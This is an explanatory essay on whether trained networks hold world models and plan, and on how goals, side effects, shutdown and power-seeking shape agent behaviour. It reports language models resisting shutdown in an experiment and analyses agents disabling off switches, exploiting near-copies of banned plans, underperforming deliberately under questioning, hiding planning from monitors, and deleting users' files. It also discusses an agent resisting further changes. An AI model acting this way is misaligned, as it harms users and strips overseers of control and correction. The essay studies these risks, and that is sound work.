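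Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent uses this information to plan. The world of 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with ten tries and eleven values of k for each, the test has 22,000 questions. A table that listed the right first action for each question, together with fixed rules for getting from any state to any other, would pass perfectly. The questioner could estimate every transition probability from the table, but the table has no world model on the narrower definition, because no part of it produces a prediction for a given state and action.

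According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a lookup table could not practically cover them all. A system that handles nearly all of them almost certainly works out its answers, and prediction is the obvious way to do so. This is a reasonable inference from the theorem, but researchers have to look inside a system to confirm it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was. The proof therefore does not cover environments with permanent damage or death, although prediction is most valuable there and an agent might well need a world model to act safely in them.

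The proofs require competence at a range of goals, so they also don't cover single-purpose systems such as the maze rat and the chess network. Language models are closer to the theorem's agents, because users can give them almost any goal in words. But their environment is infinite and changes over time, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a system whose competence nobody has measured on suitable goals.

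Richens and colleagues hope the method will help with safety, since people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would be more accurate for a more capable agent. The number of questions required is a practical obstacle. Even a quick search for the switching point takes about seven questions per transition when there are a hundred tries, or about 14,000 questions for a world of 20 states. The estimates would also be unreliable if the agent deliberately chose badly when questioned, because the method assumes that the agent is competent.

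Even a perfectly accurate world model extracted from an agent would not show what the agent will try to achieve. These theorems assume that someone else supplies the goal and that the agent is about equally competent at different goals. To infer an agent's own goal from its behaviour, an observer must already have a world model and may have to watch the agent in several environments.

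## Evidence of prediction and planning inside trained networks

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not show whether a competent agent plans with the information it encodes. To find out, researchers study a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If the network plans, its activations should contain information about future states or actions, and it should use that information to choose what to do now. Altering the information should therefore change the choice.

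Researchers find such information by probing, in which they train a small model to predict some fact, such as a later chess move, from the network's activations alone. To test whether the network uses the information, they intervene by changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether its output changes.

Probing alone is weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. They also discuss the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, but it would write "is" next either way. Hanna and Ameisen say a language model is planning only if its representation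 of a later word also affects the words it writes before that word.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. The network carries some activations from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

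Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them store routes. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves. The channels for later moves matter when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

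When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Path channels outnumber the rest, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. In a test on 10,000 moves, directly editing the routes in the channels for box and player movement made the network take a different action 88.1% of the time.

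The network starts its routes with short pieces of path beside the boxes and targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend these pieces square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights that let a path turn are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. Obstacles put negative numbers in the channels, which stop a path from continuing. The negative numbers can also spread back along a path that has reached a dead end and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

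In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes appeared in the channels with similar strength. The slightly stronger one then suppressed the other through connections between the channels. When the researchers cut these connections in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

The weights that extend paths work as part of a transition model. Given a box on a square and a push to the right, they mark the next square to the right, unless a wall is in the way. Although the network was trained by a model-free method, part of it turns a state and an action into a prediction, which meets the narrow definition of a world model, at least for the movement of boxes.

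The path channels also partly act as an evaluator. Targets raise the numbers in these channels, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the route with the higher numbers. Unlike the reward used in training, which deducted 0.1 for every step, these numbers can be as high for a long route as for a short one. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

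Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the alignment term for a system that has learned to pursue a goal by reasoning internally. They consider the mismatch with the reward harmless in this case.

The case for planning is strong here because the weights, the activations and the interventions all support it. The researchers found the main mechanisms in four more separately trained networks. They also used their account to extend what the network could do. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. However, they could not interpret 21 of the channels, and Sokoban is an unusually convenient case. The network's grids match the board, so a route can spread from square to square, but most tasks have no such layout.

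### Look-ahead in Leela

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves, but its network can also choose a move directly from a position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead to later moves when it chooses without searching. They used puzzles where the first move is hard to judge without knowing what follows, such as a sacrifice that leads to checkmate.

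The researchers changed each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the right move. Then they ran the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the odds the network gave to the right first move. A single connection that carries information from that square to the first move's landing square also had an unusually large effect. Probes could also predict the player's second move.

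Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly what procedure the network follows, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

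The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. In 45.6% of these, the winning line ended in checkmate.

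The look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection that Jenner and colleagues identified had more effect than cutting the other 4,095 in the same part of the network.

The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that training had biased the late layers toward safe play. When they shifted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

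The intervention probably did more than remove an override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. The last layer also greatly improves ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268.

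Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the position after the right move with the position after the move the network had chosen. It gave the position after the right move a higher estimate in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network could therefore identify the better result, but it didn't make this comparison when it chose a move directly. Search does, and with enough of it the full program finds the right moves.

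### Rhymes and code in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they could write well by choosing each token as they reach it. A rhyming couplet is a useful test of whether they look further ahead, because the last word has to rhyme and the rest of the line has to lead up to it.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had separated the model's activations into features, patterns that each respond to a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed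 too. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence of planning in that model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that it rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders cannot check. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They calculated the average difference between the activations for two rhymes, then added it at a single token at the end of the first line. Gemma2 9B had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering.

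Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for its rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the second line again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

That claim may be too strong, because a model could pass this test by improvising until a rhyming word happened to fit and then ending the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they altered the features for the rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the words of the original line did. The models seemed to begin the second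 line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme near its end.

The same models did plan over shorter distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

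Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a test for planning that works for any kind of text. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it promotes that word and if suppressing the feature early changes the next word, changes something in between, and removes the later word. They gave the line about the carrot to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the model's features passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word.

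The researchers also applied the test to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the other 36 were inconclusive. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item. Programmers count from zero, so the finished command needs a 1 to pick out that item. A feature for this 1 was active several tokens early, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

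An earlier version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it planned for both the right formula and a wrong one with a minus sign. It gave the right formula once the researchers suppressed the minus sign.

These results depend partly on where researchers look. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing with intervention in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied instead on the last word of the first line. The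 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of poems.

The result does not rule out planning in Qwen and Llama, which may still plan from that last word. It also does not show that Gemma prepared for its new rhyme, because the measure covers only how the line ends. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size among the Qwen models they tested, but size can't fully explain the line-break result, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model.

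Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan one kind of task at a time, and mostly where planning improves their training results. This would explain why a model can plan for "an accountant" but not for a whole line of verse. They worry that as hidden planning improves, a model could pursue a secret goal without writing down anything a monitor could read. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but recommend monitoring for it as models grow.

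### LeCun's claim about language-model agents

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has the opposite worry. He thinks that agents built on language models, which take actions such as running programs or sending messages, are dangerous because they act without foresight. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "almost none of those systems at the moment" can predict the outcome of their actions. His lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), describe such agents as mapping a state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

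Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes LeCun making a stronger claim, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols. LeCun has a commercial interest in the question, since he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop a different approach.

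His claim could mean that these agents have no world model, that their world model is unreliable, or that they don't use it when they act. Any of these faults could explain why an agent asked to free some disk space deletes a folder containing the only copies of the user's photographs.

| Fault | The agent's answer if asked beforehand what deleting the folder would do | Why it deletes the folder | What would help |
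|---|---|---|---|
| It has no world model | No better than a guess | Deleting folders has usually been the right response to a full disk | Learning what deletion does |
| Its world model is unreliable | It would free space, and copies exist elsewhere | It believes a false prediction | Checking for other copies |
| It doesn't consult its world model | The photographs would be lost | The prediction plays no part in the choice | Making the choice depend on the prediction |

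The claim that such agents have no world model is the hardest to defend, because a system that maps states to actions may also predict the effects of those actions. The Sokoban network takes in a board and outputs a move, but it works out routes in between. Both it and the chess network are counterexamples to the inference that a system with such a mapping can't predict consequences. Jenner and colleagues warn that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, and the same caution applies to the Sokoban results.

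The rhyme and coding studies are more direct evidence, but they cover only what a model is going to write. A feature for "rabbit" does not predict how a reader will respond to the poem. However, if a person asks a language model what will happen when they drop a glass on a stone floor, and it answers that the glass will probably break, it has predicted an outcome from a state and an action. That is enough for the narrow definition of a world model.

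According to Gamble, LeCun would probably reply that language models accumulate facts and become familiar with the questions people ask, without gaining a deeper model of reality. If so, their predictions should be worst in unfamiliar situations. This supports the claim that their world model is unreliable, which is more plausible than the claim that they have none.

Its reliability probably depends on the task. LeCun's exception for coding matters a lot because many agents act mainly by writing and running code. His case is stronger for physical tasks, and he points out that AI can write programs but still can't clear a dinner table.

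Maar and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models had limited ability to set out explicit plans in words. Those results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which use much newer models. A poor score also doesn't show whether the model mispredicted one action, lost track of the state, or settled for the first plan that looked plausible.

In the Dual-Frontier experiments on software tools, predictions helped reliably only when a rule determined which ones to trust. A separate world model made the predictions, so the scores don't measure how well a language model predicts the results of its own actions.

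Maar and colleagues quote a more theoretical objection from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his co-authors, who argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The amount of computation per token does limit what a model can work out before it writes anything, but an agent can write out intermediate steps, and each token gives it more computation. LeCun considers this a very inefficient way to reason, but an inefficient method can still predict what an action will do.

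The studies of trained networks give the most support to the claim that such systems don't always use information available inside them, even when it would correct their choices. Leela's network could identify the better position but selected a move that led to the worse one. The smaller Qwen models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are".

Written reasoning may not solve this problem. Maar and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers bias a language model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that justifies the answer. Similarly, an agent might decide to delete the folder and only then write a prediction that supports the decision. One test is to edit the prediction before the agent acts. If researchers change the agent's notes to state that the folder holds the only copies of the photographs, and the agent deletes it anyway, it probably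 isn't basing its choice on the prediction.

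## What a desired end state settles and what it leaves open

An agent can correctly predict that deleting a folder will destroy the only copies of someone's photographs, consider this, and delete the folder anyway. If its goal is to have 20 gigabytes of free disk space, losing the photographs doesn't affect whether it succeeds. The agent's actions depend on what its goal covers and what form the goal takes.

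The goal can be expressed as a goal test, which an outcome either passes or fails, an ordering of outcomes from best to worst, or a utility function. An ordering is sometimes not enough to choose between plans with uncertain outcomes, as in the medicine van example.

Suppose the agent finds a folder that looks like a spare copy of the photographs. It can delete the folder now, which frees the space today but has a 10% chance of destroying the only copies. Or it can compare the files first, which takes until tomorrow but is certain to lose nothing. The user would most like to have the space today with nothing lost, and would rather wait until tomorrow than lose the photographs. This ordering doesn't settle which plan is better. Two users who share it could want different plans, because deleting now could lead to the best outcome or the worst, while comparing first leads to the one in between.

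| User | Space today, nothing lost | Space tomorrow, nothing lost | Photographs lost | Score for deleting now | Score for checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In no hurry | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Facing a deadline tonight | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Which plan is better depends on whether the middle outcome is worth more or less than 0.90. This suggests a way to measure utility. If the best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the value of the middle one is the chance of success at which the user would be equally happy to gamble or to wait. Even without numbers, an ordering of the outcomes can still settle some choices between uncertain plans. For example, if two plans differ only in their risk of losing the photographs, a 5% risk is better than a 10% risk.

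A goal test ranks plans by their chance of success, as the van's punctuality score did, so the plan that ranks highest depends on what counts as success. Deleting now is certain to succeed if the goal is only to have the space today, because it frees the space even if the photographs are lost. But if the goal is to have the space by tomorrow with the photographs intact, checking first is certain to succeed.

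A goal test makes a planner stop only if the planner accepts a good enough chance of having succeeded. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then check the count. Each check raises its chance of success by less, but an agent that maximises that chance will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, as long as nothing else has a higher expected utility.

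### Side effects

Suppose the agent now knows for certain what each plan will do. Its goal is still 20 gigabytes of free space, and it prefers faster plans.

| Plan | Space freed | Time | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photograph folder | 60 GB | 5 seconds | The user loses 15 years of photographs |
| Clear out temporary files | 25 GB | 10 minutes | Some programs start slowly the next day |

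Both plans reach the goal state. With only the goal test, the agent would take whichever plan its search found first. The preference for speed makes it delete the photographs, because deleting large folders is the quickest way to free space and people's photographs are often among their largest folders.

The same thing can happen with a goal that everyone supports. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has induced tumours in every living person, because the fastest way to find a cure is to test millions of compounds on everyone at once.

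Adding "and change nothing else" to the goal would rule out clearing the temporary files, which slows some programs down, and arguably curing cancer, which changes how long people live. The agent needs to know which changes matter and how much, and that takes a far longer description than the original goal.

A human assistant would fill in most of that description without being told. Thorstad thinks advanced AI systems may do so too. He told GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, to suppose it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that the model had the relevant knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do while carrying out a long plan, because a system can fail to use information it has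 that would correct its choice, as the chess network Leela did.

### Blocking one bad plan

After losing the photographs, the user might forbid the agent to delete photographs. If the second-fastest plan is to delete the home videos, the agent will do that next time. If the user protects the videos as well, the agent might shrink every photograph to a thumbnail, since that deletes nothing. Clearing the temporary files takes ten minutes, so the agent will choose it only when the user has ruled out every faster plan.

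Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this problem with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list. When the programmers forbid it to drug anyone, it plans to pay people to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After another penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. Then it becomes capable enough to resist further changes, and discovers that it could alter people's brains directly.

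Near copies of a banned plan appear because the ban doesn't change what the planner is maximising. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably had a high value by that measure. Similar behaviour is likely to have a high value for the same reason.

According to Arbital, the problem arises when a system searches for whatever meets its criterion, has too many options for anyone to list, and lacks an exact definition of what people value. A programmer who wants a noughts-and-crosses program to avoid the centre can forbid that square, because none of the other eight is nearly the same. Chess has far too many positions to list, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep adding rules about which positions are good. Someone who wants to make people happy has too many options to list and no exact definition of happiness.

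In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted that the problem would arise in practice. He thought reasonable people wouldn't build a system to maximise a crude goal with a list of exceptions, because such a design is obviously hopeless. The article's author replied that Christiano's alternatives, which choose actions people would approve of, would probably also turn out to search for a maximum once someone worked out the details. If so, they would search for the plans that score highest on approval, even if people approve only because they misunderstand the plans.

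### Valuing how things happen

A user who says "free some space, but ask me before you delete anything personal" cares about both how the disk ends up and what the agent does along the way. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a plan ends from preferences that can also depend on what happens during the plan.

He illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. The same behaviour is a waste of money if the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, but cheap entertainment if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

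Any behaviour is optimal under some set of preferences about whole histories, a point Byrnes takes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever a system has done, we can give a value of 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history. We therefore can't predict a system's behaviour from the claim that it maximises a utility function over histories unless we also specify which histories it prefers.

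### A task and an off switch

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a report and also to accept being shut down. Byrnes calls an AI corrigible if people can turn it off or change its goals without it resisting. It must also repair its off switch if the switch breaks, and it must not press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to press it.

It is hard to get this behaviour from preferences about end states alone. Let F be the value of a finished report, S the value of being shut down before finishing, and p the probability that someone presses the switch. The agent's expected utility is

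(1 − p) × F + p × S = F − p × (F − S)

No choice of S makes the agent corrigible. If F is greater than S, the agent does better by lowering p, so it disables the switch. If S is greater, it does better by raising p, so it presses the switch or persuades the user to. If the two are equal, p makes no difference to the agent, so it has no reason to repair a broken switch.

Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this in 2024, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the switch. Thorstad questions how much the result implies about an agent that someone has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat a disgusting object than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running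 in general and still prefer to stop when a person asks.

Thorstad gives two reasons why a request might change an agent's choice. First, the request suggests that carrying on could be disastrous, which might lower F below S. This works only if the agent cares about the disaster. An agent that values only finished reports may conclude that its report will ruin the user and still value the report just as much. Second, the agent may care about respecting people's requests, so a history in which it ignores one is worse even if the outcome is the same. This abandons Thornley's assumption and gives the agent preferences about the course of events.

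Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

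This is roughly what one would expect of a system given a task and no reason to value shutdown. It could also reflect confusion about the instructions, since researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down. The models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave if the stakes were high.

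### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes suggests that an AI should give each plan two scores, one for how well it achieves the task and one for how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". A goal about the end state can't replace the second score, because an AI that only had to make sure people were in control eventually could take control from them now and hand it back much later.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user will press the switch before the report is finished. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.8 for the task and 1 for control, while disabling it scores 1 for the task and 0 for control. If the AI averages the two scores, leaving the switch alone gets 0.9 and disabling it gets 0.5, so the AI leaves it alone.

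A different weighting could be dangerous. With 60% of the weight on the task, leaving the switch alone still scores higher than disabling it, by 0.88 to 0.60. But if the chance that the user will press the switch rises to 90%, the score for leaving it alone falls to 0.46, so the AI would disable the switch when the user was likely to press it. Byrnes allows for something more complicated than a weighted average. One option would be to reject any plan with a low control score, however well it does on the task.

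A common objection is that a strong planner won't keep rules about its conduct. It might rewrite itself to remove them, or build a successor without them. Byrnes replies that an AI would do this deliberately only if it chose a plan to do so, and such a plan would score very badly on keeping people in control. He admits his argument doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident.

Byrnes's reply works only if the AI's idea of control continues to match what people mean by it. A stronger planner will find more plans that satisfy the idea but not its purpose, just as shrinking photographs satisfies a rule against deleting them. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when a plan leads to situations where the idea becomes unreliable, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He calls this a hard and open question, and says he wouldn't bet his life that "the humans will remain in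 control" is exactly the right idea.

Preferences about histories aren't enough by themselves, either. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that an earlier method used them and still gave the AI no reason to repair its off switch. Another commenter considered a preference for histories in which the AI turns off whenever someone presses the switch, but an AI could satisfy this by making sure that nobody ever presses it. The user wants the switch to work if they decide to press it, and that depends on what would happen in cases that may never arise.

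Byrnes also accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also keeps people in control. He thinks this is unavoidable, but that the second AI would still be useful because it can invent things and carry out long plans. People, for example, care about how they get results as well as the results themselves, and they have still invented rocket engines.

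### Whether intelligence brings good ends

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent planner would work out for itself that it should protect the photographs. On his view, reason can tell people what is true, but beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Someone who believes that a bridge has collapsed will turn back if they want to stay alive. Reasoning can change what they want as a means, such as crossing the bridge, but it does so by serving something else they already want.

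Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to AI. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to refer to skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

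Some moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, would object that these facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. A superintelligent planner would then discover that it is wrong to give people tumours, and would lose any wish to do so. Bostrom has several replies:

- The planner might have other desires strong enough to override the new motive.
- It could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs in question.
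- Its mind might be so unlike a human one that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.
- Understanding moral facts may take some ability beyond skill at planning, which the planner could lack.

He supports the last reply with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

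A realist could answer that moral understanding can't be separated so neatly from the rest of intelligence. A planner that predicts people well must understand their moral arguments, and if some of those arguments are correct, nothing obvious would stop it from recognising that. But a planner can predict that people will call something wrong without caring whether it is wrong, just as a fraudster can understand exactly why his victims will be upset. Hardly anyone has shown how to establish all three claims the realist's objection needs: that moral facts exist, that every capable planner would come to understand them, and that this understanding would outweigh whatever else the planner wants.

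Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not how likely each one is. His further claim that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than humanlike values is less secure. He made it in 2012, before developers trained language models on vast amounts of human writing. Thorstad argues that these models show moral understanding, and that this makes an AI less likely to sacrifice everyone for a cancer cure.

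### Why different ends can favour the same means

A burglar driving to a break-in and a patient driving to the doctor both want a working car with a full tank. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises this. Some things help with many different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would have a use for all of them. For example, it will calculate more digits if nobody turns it off or gives it another goal.

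Bostrom gives exceptions, such as an agent with reliable advisers, which may not need much knowledge, and an agent that others won't trust, which could gain by changing its goals. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Thorstad objects that "this would help an agent achieve its goal" doesn't imply "the agent will pursue this". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out every rival. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would want power so much that it would disempower humanity to get it, and this is much harder than showing that power is useful. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism,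 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument also has to explain what it means to promote a goal.

Some researchers have tried to prove convergence by counting goals. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. If we know nothing about what it wants and treat each state as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 75% chance that it would rather avoid shutdown. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which implies that keeping options open is better under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

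Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep. If there are 12 of these and three other states, the chance that the agent's favourite is a sheep-counting state is 80%. Either adding such states would make AI safe, which is hard to believe, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He also points out that training doesn't pick goals at random. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

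Even random goals don't support everything on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such goals would bias an agent towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but he doesn't think they would bias it towards seeking power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries over final outcomes that it can still choose. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, it is at least as good for any utility function, because the agent can ignore the extra ones. Many positions can't be compared in this way. A fishing fleet and a farm make different outcomes possible, so which is better to own depends on what the agent wants. But an agent with almost absolute power could bring about nearly any outcome,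 so its position would be at least roughly as good as any other, whatever its final goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power.

This doesn't refute the bank robbery example, because an agent may object to what it would have to do to gain power. But the objection has to be part of what the agent values, and strong enough to outweigh an enormous gain. Good behaviour that only serves some other goal is less reliable. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates with people because this helps it calculate pi would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear how hard it will be to reliably train such tendencies out of an agent.

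## How capable planning reaches bad ends when the goal is missing or wrong

A machine built to calculate pi has a goal that someone could find and change. Some alignment arguments predict disaster even from systems with no such goal inside them. This seems contradictory, because planning requires some ranking of outcomes.

In a written conversation in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the part of the brain that recognises objects isn't trying to bring anything about. He asked why a planning system couldn't likewise choose which plans to output without preferring any particular result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to some outcome. He argued that a system that preferred no outcome to any other would do no better than twitch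 at random.

If a planner has no goal of its own and its plans still work, something else has ranked them. A user may have set a task, a developer may have kept only the plans that succeed, or training may have rewarded some behaviour over the rest. A score that stands in for what people want may also have ranked them.

### A goal that comes from outside

Ngo imagined a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other, even when the situation is hypothetical. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be somewhat safer than one that acts for itself. But the same, unmodified system would produce dangerous plans if someone gave it a description of the real world. Nate Soares, who moderated their conversation, noted that writing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single extra command could remove the difference.

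A story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), shows how this might happen. Someone has built a language model with no wants and no memory between answers, which can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. They ask for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When they ask for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

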